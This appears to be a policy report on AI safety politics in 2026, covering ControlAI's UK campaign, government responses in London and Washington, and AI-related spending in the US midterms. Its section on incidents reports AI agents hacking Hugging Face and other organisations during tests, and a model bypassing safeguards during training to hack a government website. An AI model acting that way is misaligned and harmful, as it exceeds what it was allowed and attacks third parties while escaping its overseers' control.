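ControlAI, a campaign group run by Andrea Miotti, wants countries to prohibit superintelligence. The group says it began systematically briefing British parliamentarians in November 2024, a few months before ministers first postponed the bill. By December 2025, more than 100 UK lawmakers supported its campaign (California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*).

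The most detailed count is in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum. On 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the two Houses, so about 7% of MPs had signed. The latest figure, from August 2026, is "over 125" (ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*).

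ControlAI persuaded most of these people in meetings. It held more than 160, including one with the prime minister's office, and relied almost entirely on approaching strangers. Its British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, but *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* attributes only about five to ten signatures to them.

The campaign's supporters came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Viscount Camrose, who had been AI minister while Sunak's government was refusing to legislate. By July 2026, Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, was leading the campaign, and its aim was to get the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security (Fortune, 2026).

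The total of 125 overstates support for a ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligence would compromise national security but asks only for the binding regulation that Labour had promised, so an MP could sign it and still oppose a ban.

In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI that called for a ban on superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can neutralise or get round the human authorities responsible. It would also let the government monitor and restrict the resources needed to build such a system. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the bill, but the government said it wasn't the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's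 help.

Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a smaller measure, an amendment to a cyber security bill that would have created a "kill switch", a last-resort power to halt a runaway AI system before it damaged critical infrastructure (TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government rejected this too, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

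ControlAI had gained attention and access in under two years. Its influence on Sobel's bill is easy to trace because it supplied the text. But ministers controlled most of Parliament's time, and there is no sign that the campaign had brought the promised law any closer by September.

### Two committees ask for a law

Sobel also chaired the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers. On 14 September the committee called for an AI bill and a single independent regulator that could set codes of practice and punish companies. It also pointed out that nobody in Britain had the legal power to test a model before release or to stop a company releasing a dangerous one, as ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reported.

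Although Sobel supported ControlAI, much of this report belonged to the tradition of AI ethics rather than AI safety. The committee wanted to prohibit manipulative techniques and some kinds of profiling, impose stricter duties on riskier uses, and make organisations tell people when AI affects them. It also proposed powers over models, which the AI-safety community would have welcomed.

The Commons business and science committee came much closer to the community's agenda. It wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause dangerous training runs, block the release of a model and require independent checks of companies' safety claims. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists ten gaps the committee found in British safeguards, including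 no duty to report incidents and near misses.

In its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, the committee calculated that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argued that small businesses in particular would adopt AI more confidently if the law protected them. The committee was trying to persuade ministers, who had postponed the bill for the sake of growth, that passing it would help the economy grow.

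## Did the AI incidents of 2026 revive government concern?

The incidents revived concern in both Washington and London, but the two governments responded very differently. By the end of November, Andy Burnham had made human control of AI one of his government's main aims and put new money into testing. Donald Trump had signed a voluntary accord with six companies and renamed the technology, but continued to reject regulation. Neither government had placed a binding safety duty on the companies that build frontier models. Concern had begun to revive before the incidents, with both governments reacting to new models' hacking skills before the public had heard of any breach.

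### The spring models and the June order

The UK AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete without help. That length had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This raised yearly growth from a little less than threefold to more than fivefold, and models released after February were improving faster still. AISI calls this set of tests narrow, so the numbers don't measure how well a model would do against a defended company.

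British ministers responded by advising business leaders. On 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote in *AI cyber threats* that serious attacks had always depended on a few highly skilled criminals, and that AI models were becoming able to do some of this work.

In Washington, Anthropic's Mythos model had a bigger effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that Mythos and similar models disrupted Trump's hands-off strategy. Officials drafted an executive order, which Trump postponed in May and signed on 2 June. The drafts had asked companies to give the government 90 days with a powerful model before release, and the final text cut this to 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Defense One's headline was *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive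 order* (2026).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs security agencies to design classified tests of models' cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and Trump added a clause that says this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. The order's firm deadlines apply to federal agencies, which had to strengthen their own defences.

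Joe Biden's order used a crude compute threshold, but it required companies to report. Donald Trump's June order uses a much better test of danger but leaves companies free to ignore it. It also does not cover biological weapons or loss of control. Hindustan Times calls the order a win for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who both wanted security to count for more. The order shows little sign of the AI-safety community's influence.

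### The breaches

Between 11 and 13 July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models. The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

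Other disclosures followed. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic admitted its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. On 22 October governments and companies around the world took websites offline as a precaution because AI models had discovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web uses. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* covers both the OpenAI hack and the PHP flaws.

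In 2023 officials had to take the risk of losing control of AI largely on trust. The 2026 incidents gave them examples of AI systems doing serious things their makers hadn't intended. The examples were limited, since OpenAI found its agents and moved to contain them, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a permanent loss of control. But they answered the complaint, common during the fight over SB 1047, that nobody had demonstrated the danger.

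### Warnings from inside the companies

Later that summer, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They said that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

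In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi strongly supports the letter and says so many people could sign it because it asks only for preparation and avoids spelling out how bad the danger might be. The signatures are therefore good evidence that staff expected automated research soon and were worried about it, but they don't show that all 1,224 signatories feared extinction.

Jacob Coxon was much blunter when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He said the race to self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 9 September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%.

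British politicians took notice the same day, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty on superintelligence. In the Commons, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it might also provide solutions. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. That didn't settle whether the report was right. If it was, Anthropic had withheld a model, as Matt Clifford told MPs in 2023 any leading company could.

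On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. He committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for rivals. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that in November he published a second part with principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and ways to manage the pace of development.

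David Sacks replied that companies worried about speed should slow themselves down, which is a fair test of their sincerity. Anthropic partly passed it on 30 November, when Amodei announced a six-week delay to the next stage of developing its newest model, the Associated Press reported. But six weeks is not long, and the employees had already explained in their letter that companies wouldn't go much further alone because each would lose ground to competitors that carried on.

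Sacks's allies also suspected that the leading companies wanted rules that would protect them. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which made its warnings easier to dismiss as marketing. But its prospectus also listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors. Companies include such lists partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the listing doesn't prove that Anthropic believed in the risk, but it is hard to explain as marketing.

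### Trump's response

On 13 September Trump said in Ireland that "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen, and that "whoever wins AI wins". The same month, he called a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needed. By 25 September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) had contrasted his position even with Xi Jinping's.

That same day, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. The dialogue is the closest Washington came to the international effort that the employees had asked for, but it sets no limits on anyone's models, and there is no evidence that the letter prompted it.

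On 29 September Trump had lunch with AI executives at the White House, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary accord. It covers internal testing of models, independent outside audits and supervision by company boards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. In November the administration still hadn't explained how it would check that companies were complying (Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa*).

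Biden had also begun with voluntary promises, in July 2023, and three months later ordered companies to report their largest training runs. Trump followed his accord with a study, putting Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force in early October. It had 120 days to recommend what the government should do on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity, technical standards and how AI companies report breaches. Trump also asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. TechRadar sees the task force as an admission that federal policy can't consist only of promises from companies. That may prove right, but the task force's recommendations were not due until early 2027.

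### Why CAISI became CAISSI

Howard Lutnick wanted "safety" out of the title when he renamed the American testing body in June 2025 (FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*). A second name change, in late September 2026, had more to do with branding. Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which he thought better conveyed the technology's promise. He told reporters that the old term used "a fake word" (Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*).

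Trump's order is almost certainly why CAISI became CAISSI, because the center had the old term in its title. The new name was in use by 12 October. The Pentagon renamed its own AI office on 13 November and kept the same programmes (The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026)). The order applies the new term to everything federal law already calls AI, so the center's subject has not changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists essentially the same tasks that Lutnick gave the center in 2025.

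Control of the center changed more than its work did. In June, Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Trump's new order, Hindustan Times reported. They also made it take down its announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Lutnick had already invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, to help manage the center, according to Reuters. A White House official blamed the later plan to move senior staff on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

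In November two former officials said anonymously that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. The Associated Press reported that critics worried about the center's independence, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more money and prominence. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped. NIST's news list does include at least one document the center published under its new name, a guide to handling incidents during training and testing, but the public can't learn from advice to developers how dangerous a particular model is.

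### Bills and inquiries in Congress

Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, found Democrats in mid-September agreeing that the matter was urgent and disagreeing about nearly everything else. Barack Obama was privately urging them to make AI a priority. The proposals before Congress varied enormously:

- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators.
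- John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.
- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee with members from both parties and the power to compel evidence.
- Senator Josh Hawley was investigating existential risk from AI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded that OpenAI let federal reviewers examine its models.

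The Thune–Klobuchar plan is closest to what the AI-safety community asked for in 2023, and Thune's involvement gave it a better start than the one-page licensing framework Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published that year. But Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, opposed an emergency moratorium and warned against rushing into rules that Congress didn't understand. He wanted a summit with Trump and the company heads first. Any law would also have to survive Trump's veto, and Basu thought agreement on federal regulation before the end of the year was almost unimaginable. In November the Associated Press still described the industry as one that the government largely trusted to police itself.

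### Burnham changes his mind

Burnham took office in July with a domestic programme, which Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) expected him to struggle to balance against a harsher international situation. He later admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to give the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. By November he was "extremely relieved" to have done so, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

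On 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary", but didn't name a bill. He compared the UK AISI with the factory inspectorate of 1833, whose first four inspectors were responsible for thousands of mills. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. It's a good argument for having expert institutions, but unlike the factory inspectors, the UK AISI has no laws to enforce.

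Twelve days later, ahead of the Budget on 28 October, the government promised an additional £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a laboratory that would use AI to detect and track biological threats. The £120 million is nearly two years of the institute's existing budget. Both sums are probably part of the £500 million for AI security that Burnham cited in November. Ministers still justified the spending partly on the grounds of economic growth, arguing that Britain would benefit from AI only if its infrastructure and businesses could withstand attacks.

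In late November a cyberattack led the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline. Burnham told MPs that the attack's speed and nature indicated that AI tools had enabled it. He was interpreting an ongoing investigation, and no official finding had established the cause or who was responsible. Payments continued, and there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data.

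Burnham received the letter from the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, that weekend, and the government published it on 30 November (de Zoete and Burnikell 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). In the passages Burnham read to MPs, they say that companies are using AI to build their next models and that the trend is accelerating. They call it highly uncertain whether AI will build better AI with no human involvement, but write that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times). They also warn that signs of such a process may appear only once it has started (UA.News, *British PM to create AI committee*).

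This last point matters most for policy because, if the signs do come late, a government that waits for proof before writing rules or preparing to intervene could act too late. Officials would then need advance warning from the companies, which is hard to guarantee when access is voluntary.

Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November. He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit he will host on 27–28 November 2027. It would rest on four principles:

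- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait a year for this. The UK AISI was to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and he offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He also expected King Charles to host a meeting on AI principles that Friday.

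At home, Burnham presented his Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as part of his answer to the attack. The bill would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it would not yet apply to the department that had been attacked. The Prime Minister's Office promised an amendment, but it would only commit ministers to reviewing whether the bill should cover government services.

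### Words, money and binding duties

| | Washington | London |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Trump dismisses the warnings and wants to win a race with China | Burnham says people must always keep control of AI |
| Money for testing | About $10 million a year for CAISSI | An extra £120 million for the UK AISI |
| New bodies | A temporary task force under Clayton | A cabinet committee under Burnham and a biosecurity laboratory |
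| Voluntary measures | Up to 30 days of early access, and the September accord | Access to models by agreement, and a request for openness |
| Binding safety duties on frontier developers | None at federal level | None |

Trump and Burnham were much closer on binding law than their speeches suggest. One technology executive quoted by ITPro wanted Britain to make transparency a condition of operating in the country, and Burnham could have proposed this without waiting for the G20. In the United States, only state laws put such duties on frontier developers.

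### Whose influence was it?

Events explain much of the timing. The new models' hacking skills were enough to prompt Trump's June order, and the breaches made it harder for either government to treat AI agents like any other product. But the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the institute's letter came too late to explain everything Burnham did. Narayan had said on 12 October that the prime minister had made AI a central focus of the G20 presidency, and the Budget money was settled by then or soon after. The attack and the letter more plausibly explain why Burnham created the cabinet committee when he did, and why he spoke so directly about losing control.

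Company leaders had excellent access to politicians. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before his statement. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's essay had convinced him that development must slow down. But Trump accepted only voluntary measures, such as outside audits, similar to those Amodei and Sam Altman had already offered. He showed no interest in helping them coordinate a slower pace. OpenAI also asked for more money and support for the federal testing center, but the center's small budget was still unchanged by November.

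Public concern probably added urgency but didn't determine what governments did. Tom's Hardware cites a poll in which 79% of Americans thought AI safety was more important than having frontier models. Trump treated this concern as a branding problem. In London, The Week reports, Politico's Andrew McDonald thought Downing Street needed to "show that it has a grip on the issue". A minister could do that with a cyber plan and reassuring interviews.

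The AI-safety community's strongest claim to influence is over what Burnham said about AI improving itself, because the link is unusually easy to trace. The British institute's remit included loss of control of AI from its first day, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and people from the community helped to staff it. Three years later, its directors described that danger in a letter, and the prime minister read parts of the letter to MPs the next day.

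That November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also said the country should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, and the Bank of England raised the risks of frontier models, the Cyprus Mail reported. Without the UK AISI, Burnham would almost certainly still have talked about cyberattacks. He would have been less likely to talk about AI that builds its own successors, though Amodei and Hassabis could have raised it with him. His office credits his conversations with company heads as well as the institute. De Zoete came from Conservative politics, so the community can claim only part of the credit for the letter.

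By November 2026, the American testing body's list of dangers did not include loss of control, and the body had no permanent director who could have written to the president.

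## How did AI safety figure in the 2026 congressional elections?

In 2026, people worried about advanced AI had large election funds of their own for the first time, and two of the people best known for writing state AI laws won seats in the House. On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress by margins hardly anyone had predicted. Candidates had talked about AI all year, but mostly about data centres, jobs, children and technology billionaires. The AI-safety community gained allies in Washington, but the results don't show that voters share its fear of catastrophe.

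### The rival funds

Investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, in August 2025 with about $100 million, a month after the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate with them. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to Gage. The donors wanted light federal rules that would override state laws.

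The AI political funds followed the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which was to collect a very large sum, use it to punish politicians who backed unwelcome rules, and spread the rest among allies in both parties. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that one fund, Think Big, supported Democrats and another, American Mission, supported Republicans, while a non-profit arm could run adverts about AI without naming its donors.

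Former congressman Brad Carson founded Public First in response, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), a Hebrew account of a Politico investigation. Most of its known money came from Anthropic, with further donations from Dario Amodei and some of the company's researchers. Public First wanted binding rules for frontier developers. It too had a fund for each party, hoping to keep AI safety from becoming a Democratic cause.

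Two smaller funds, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, belonged to the populists. Guardrails Alliance drew support from AI-industry employees and teachers' unions. Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, helped lead Tomorrow Together. Both funds focused mainly on defeating candidates, and Guardrails Alliance said it wanted to make AI money "politically toxic".

The two big networks concentrated on primaries. Leading the Future thought its money did more there to make a candidate better known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Public First often picked people who already worked on AI, such as Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican with a bill on nuclear risks from AI systems. Most of the networks' adverts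 were about healthcare, the cost of living or corruption, according to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a forum post from earlier in the campaign, so voters would rarely have guessed what the funds were for.

### How much they spent

Public First claims to have spent over $63 million, and a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit puts Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more. Gage gives much lower figures from a tracker run by the publication Transformer: by 6 November, all the pro-regulation funds, including the populist ones, had spent a total of $44.4 million, and their opponents $27.9 million.

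Gage's figures cover only independent expenditures, meaning money a fund spends directly to support or oppose a named candidate. They leave out staff, polling, general adverts about AI and gifts to other committees, such as the $3 million Public First gave to a group supporting Scott Wiener in California. The tracker also records gifts between committees, but as a separate category, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*.

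Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group says this breaks disclosure rules. Both counts put the pro-regulation side ahead. Spending outside the narrow category probably accounts for most of the gap between the two counts, and the filings due on 3 December should help to show whether it does.

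Neither side was among the giants of the campaign. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million and Fairshake spent $166 million.

### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future, which represented the industry's side, backed 48 candidates for Congress. Of these, 41 had won when Bloomberg counted, with two races still uncalled. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 won. On those numbers the industry did far better, with a success rate of 85% against 59%.

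A political fund can back winners in nearly every race without changing any result if it supports candidates in safe seats. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Gage counts three competitive races that it entered directly to support Republicans, and it lost all three. The largest effort was in South Carolina, where two linked funds spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points.

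Public First's record mostly followed party lines, with its Democrats winning and most of its Republicans losing. In Florida's 25th district, it backed Scott Singer, a Republican, against Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in the primary. Moskowitz won. Party is the obvious reason the industry's candidate beat the safety movement's candidate in a year when voters were supposedly punishing the industry.

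The populists claim that all eleven of their targets lost, but they count Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both funds opposed him. Nine of the ten people were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. A Democratic wave can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost after Guardrails Alliance spent against him.

Backing a winning candidate doesn't guarantee their support either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Spending in safe seats may still get members to listen, though. Leading the Future mostly needs Congress not to act, and a few well-placed members can often block legislation.

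### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. In October 2025 he announced that he would run for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. He raised $1.2 million on the first day, with help from AI-safety donors, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. The super PAC Leading the Future made him its main target.

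It spent about $8 million against Bores. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and other pro-safety funds brought the total on his side to $19 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Micah Lasher won the Democratic primary that June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second.

Bores's defeat was less of a victory for the industry than it looks, because the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he wouldn't be taking his cues from them. He had also been the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, had put $10 million behind him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) claims that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. If so, the attacks may even have helped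 Bores by making him better known.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, thinks the real audience for the spending was other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show them that anyone who regulated AI without the industry's consent would face well-funded opposition, while Public First wanted to show that such a person would also have wealthy backers. Both partly succeeded, though a state legislator may reasonably doubt that anyone would spend $19 million to support them.

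But the attack caused problems for its funders. Many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Wiener, Rutinel and Foushee

The community's clearest success was the election of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, to San Francisco's House seat. The city would have elected a Democrat anyway, so Public First's money could only have affected which Democrat won.

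Manny Rutinel won Colorado's 8th district, a much less secure seat, and made his record on AI central to his campaign. But the Colorado law he helped write is about discrimination by algorithms, a concern of AI ethics. Public First was evidently willing to support a politician who would regulate AI companies for reasons other than safety.

Safety money is more likely to have decided Foushee's primary in North Carolina. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that she narrowly beat a progressive challenger, Nida Allam, after a Public First fund spent more than $1.6 million. That could have been enough in such a close race, although we can't know whether she would have won without it.

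### Anger about data centres

According to ynet, no Democratic campaign advert mentioned data centres from 2020 to 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 election. All parties together spent more than $380 million on television adverts about data centres, with Democrats outspending Republicans by over three to one, according to *Democrats who oppose AI data centres win key midterm races across US*, Head Topics' copy of an Associated Press report.

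Voters also decided directly on data centres, siding against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures by most counts soon after the election. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* later put the figure at 44 of 45. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that about half of the measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Cato is a libertarian think tank that dislikes such bans, but its caution is fair, because towns that vote on data centres are likely to be ones where people already object to them.

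People's reasons for opposing data centres had little to do with AI catastrophe. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes a national survey of 1,000 adults in August, in which 65% opposed a data centre in their community. When the researchers asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, a figure that includes people who dislike technology companies for any reason.

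The Center for AI Safety, which wants strict rules, did not claim these votes for its cause. It warned that a company refused permission to build in one state can build in another, or abroad, and that better algorithms can make models more capable without new buildings. It also acknowledged that it was hard to tell how far fears of unemployment, harm to children or loss of control had affected people's choices.

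Fear of an AI catastrophe did reach the campaign. On election night Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used the AI-safety community's main worry to criticise rich men, attacking "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their product might cause human extinction. In Michigan's Senate race the winner, Abdul El-Sayed, favoured a pause on AI development, and his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had also said that development must slow down. A pro-AI group still spent about $1 million on Rogers.

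### What the exit polls asked

| Subject of the question | Poll | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How far data centres affected the person's vote for Congress | NBC exit poll | 23% "crucial", 33% a "major" factor |
| Building a new data centre in the person's community | NBC exit poll | 76% opposed |
| Whether AI will do more to help or hurt society | NBC exit poll | 57% hurt |
| The most important issue facing the country | NBC poll, October | 3% AI data centres |

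Journalists added the first two figures together to report that 56% of voters had treated the subject as important, but they disagree about what the subject was. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* calls it "data centers", Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) calls it "AI data centers", and Gage's guide calls it "AI and data centers". If the question was about data centers, it would tell us much less about AI than Gage's wording suggests. The third row is also uncertain, because The New Republic gives 57% and NDTV Profit gives two-thirds for the same poll.

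The 56% and the 3% are compatible because a voter can call several issues a major factor but can name only one as the most important. According to the Center for AI Safety, more voters gave weight to corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement than to AI and data centres. None of the reported questions mentioned weapons, loss of control or extinction.

### Were voters judging Trump?

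Industry figures said that voters had simply rejected an unpopular president. They have an interest in saying so, but there is good evidence for it. In New Jersey's 2nd district, Zack Mullock, a Democrat, beat Representative Jeff Van Drew, who had won by 17 points in 2024 and had supported a hated data centre being built there. But Mullock told The New Republic he wasn't sure how much the data centre had mattered overall. He said voters most often asked whether he would be a decent human being and, much less often, about prices. Many also complained about Iran.

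CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted Republican. Democrats who featured data centres in their adverts tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centres, suggests this was because Democrats gained little by mentioning them once Republicans had turned against them too. The Democrats who ran these adverts may also have been competing in harder seats.

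In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after adjusting for party, ideology and background. The issue may have won Democrats votes, but people also adopt the opinions of candidates they already like, and a single survey can't separate the two effects. Data centres probably added to a landslide that would have happened without them, partly by giving voters a local example of high bills and powerful friends of the president. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the AI-safety community, also gives AI a limited role, ranking it as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash.

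### What the new Congress can do

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Wiblin's count. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a united Democratic party would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

Congress can block a bill without the president's signature. Democrats mostly want federal AI rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, so Congress is now far less likely to override the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Leading the Future's main aim was to have Congress override such state laws.

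Committee chairs will also be able to demand documents and compel executives to testify. Democratic leaders in the House have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. Wiblin wants company staff to say under oath which models they are training and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. Since Trump ended the reporting duty, officials have relied on the companies to volunteer much of this information.

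Several proposals for new laws closely resemble what the community wanted in 2023:

- Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable safety standards written by NIST, independent audits before a model's release, and compulsory incident reports.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let people sue a developer when its AI causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person.
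- The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act have support in both parties, which gives them a better chance in the Senate.

Democrats still disagree about licensing, liability and taxes. Before the election, House Democrats resisted GAAIA, a bipartisan AI bill, because they didn't want to give Republicans a success, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Their larger majority may let them write a stronger bill, but Trump can veto it. The delay has also used up time that GAAIA's defenders wanted for building up federal expertise.

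Lawmakers could avoid a direct fight with Trump by adding AI measures to a bill he needs, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin suggests starting with proper funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also thinks large majorities would support protecting models from Chinese theft and tightening controls on chip exports, and possibly protecting whistleblowers. The Senate can also question and reject Trump's nominees for posts that deal with AI.

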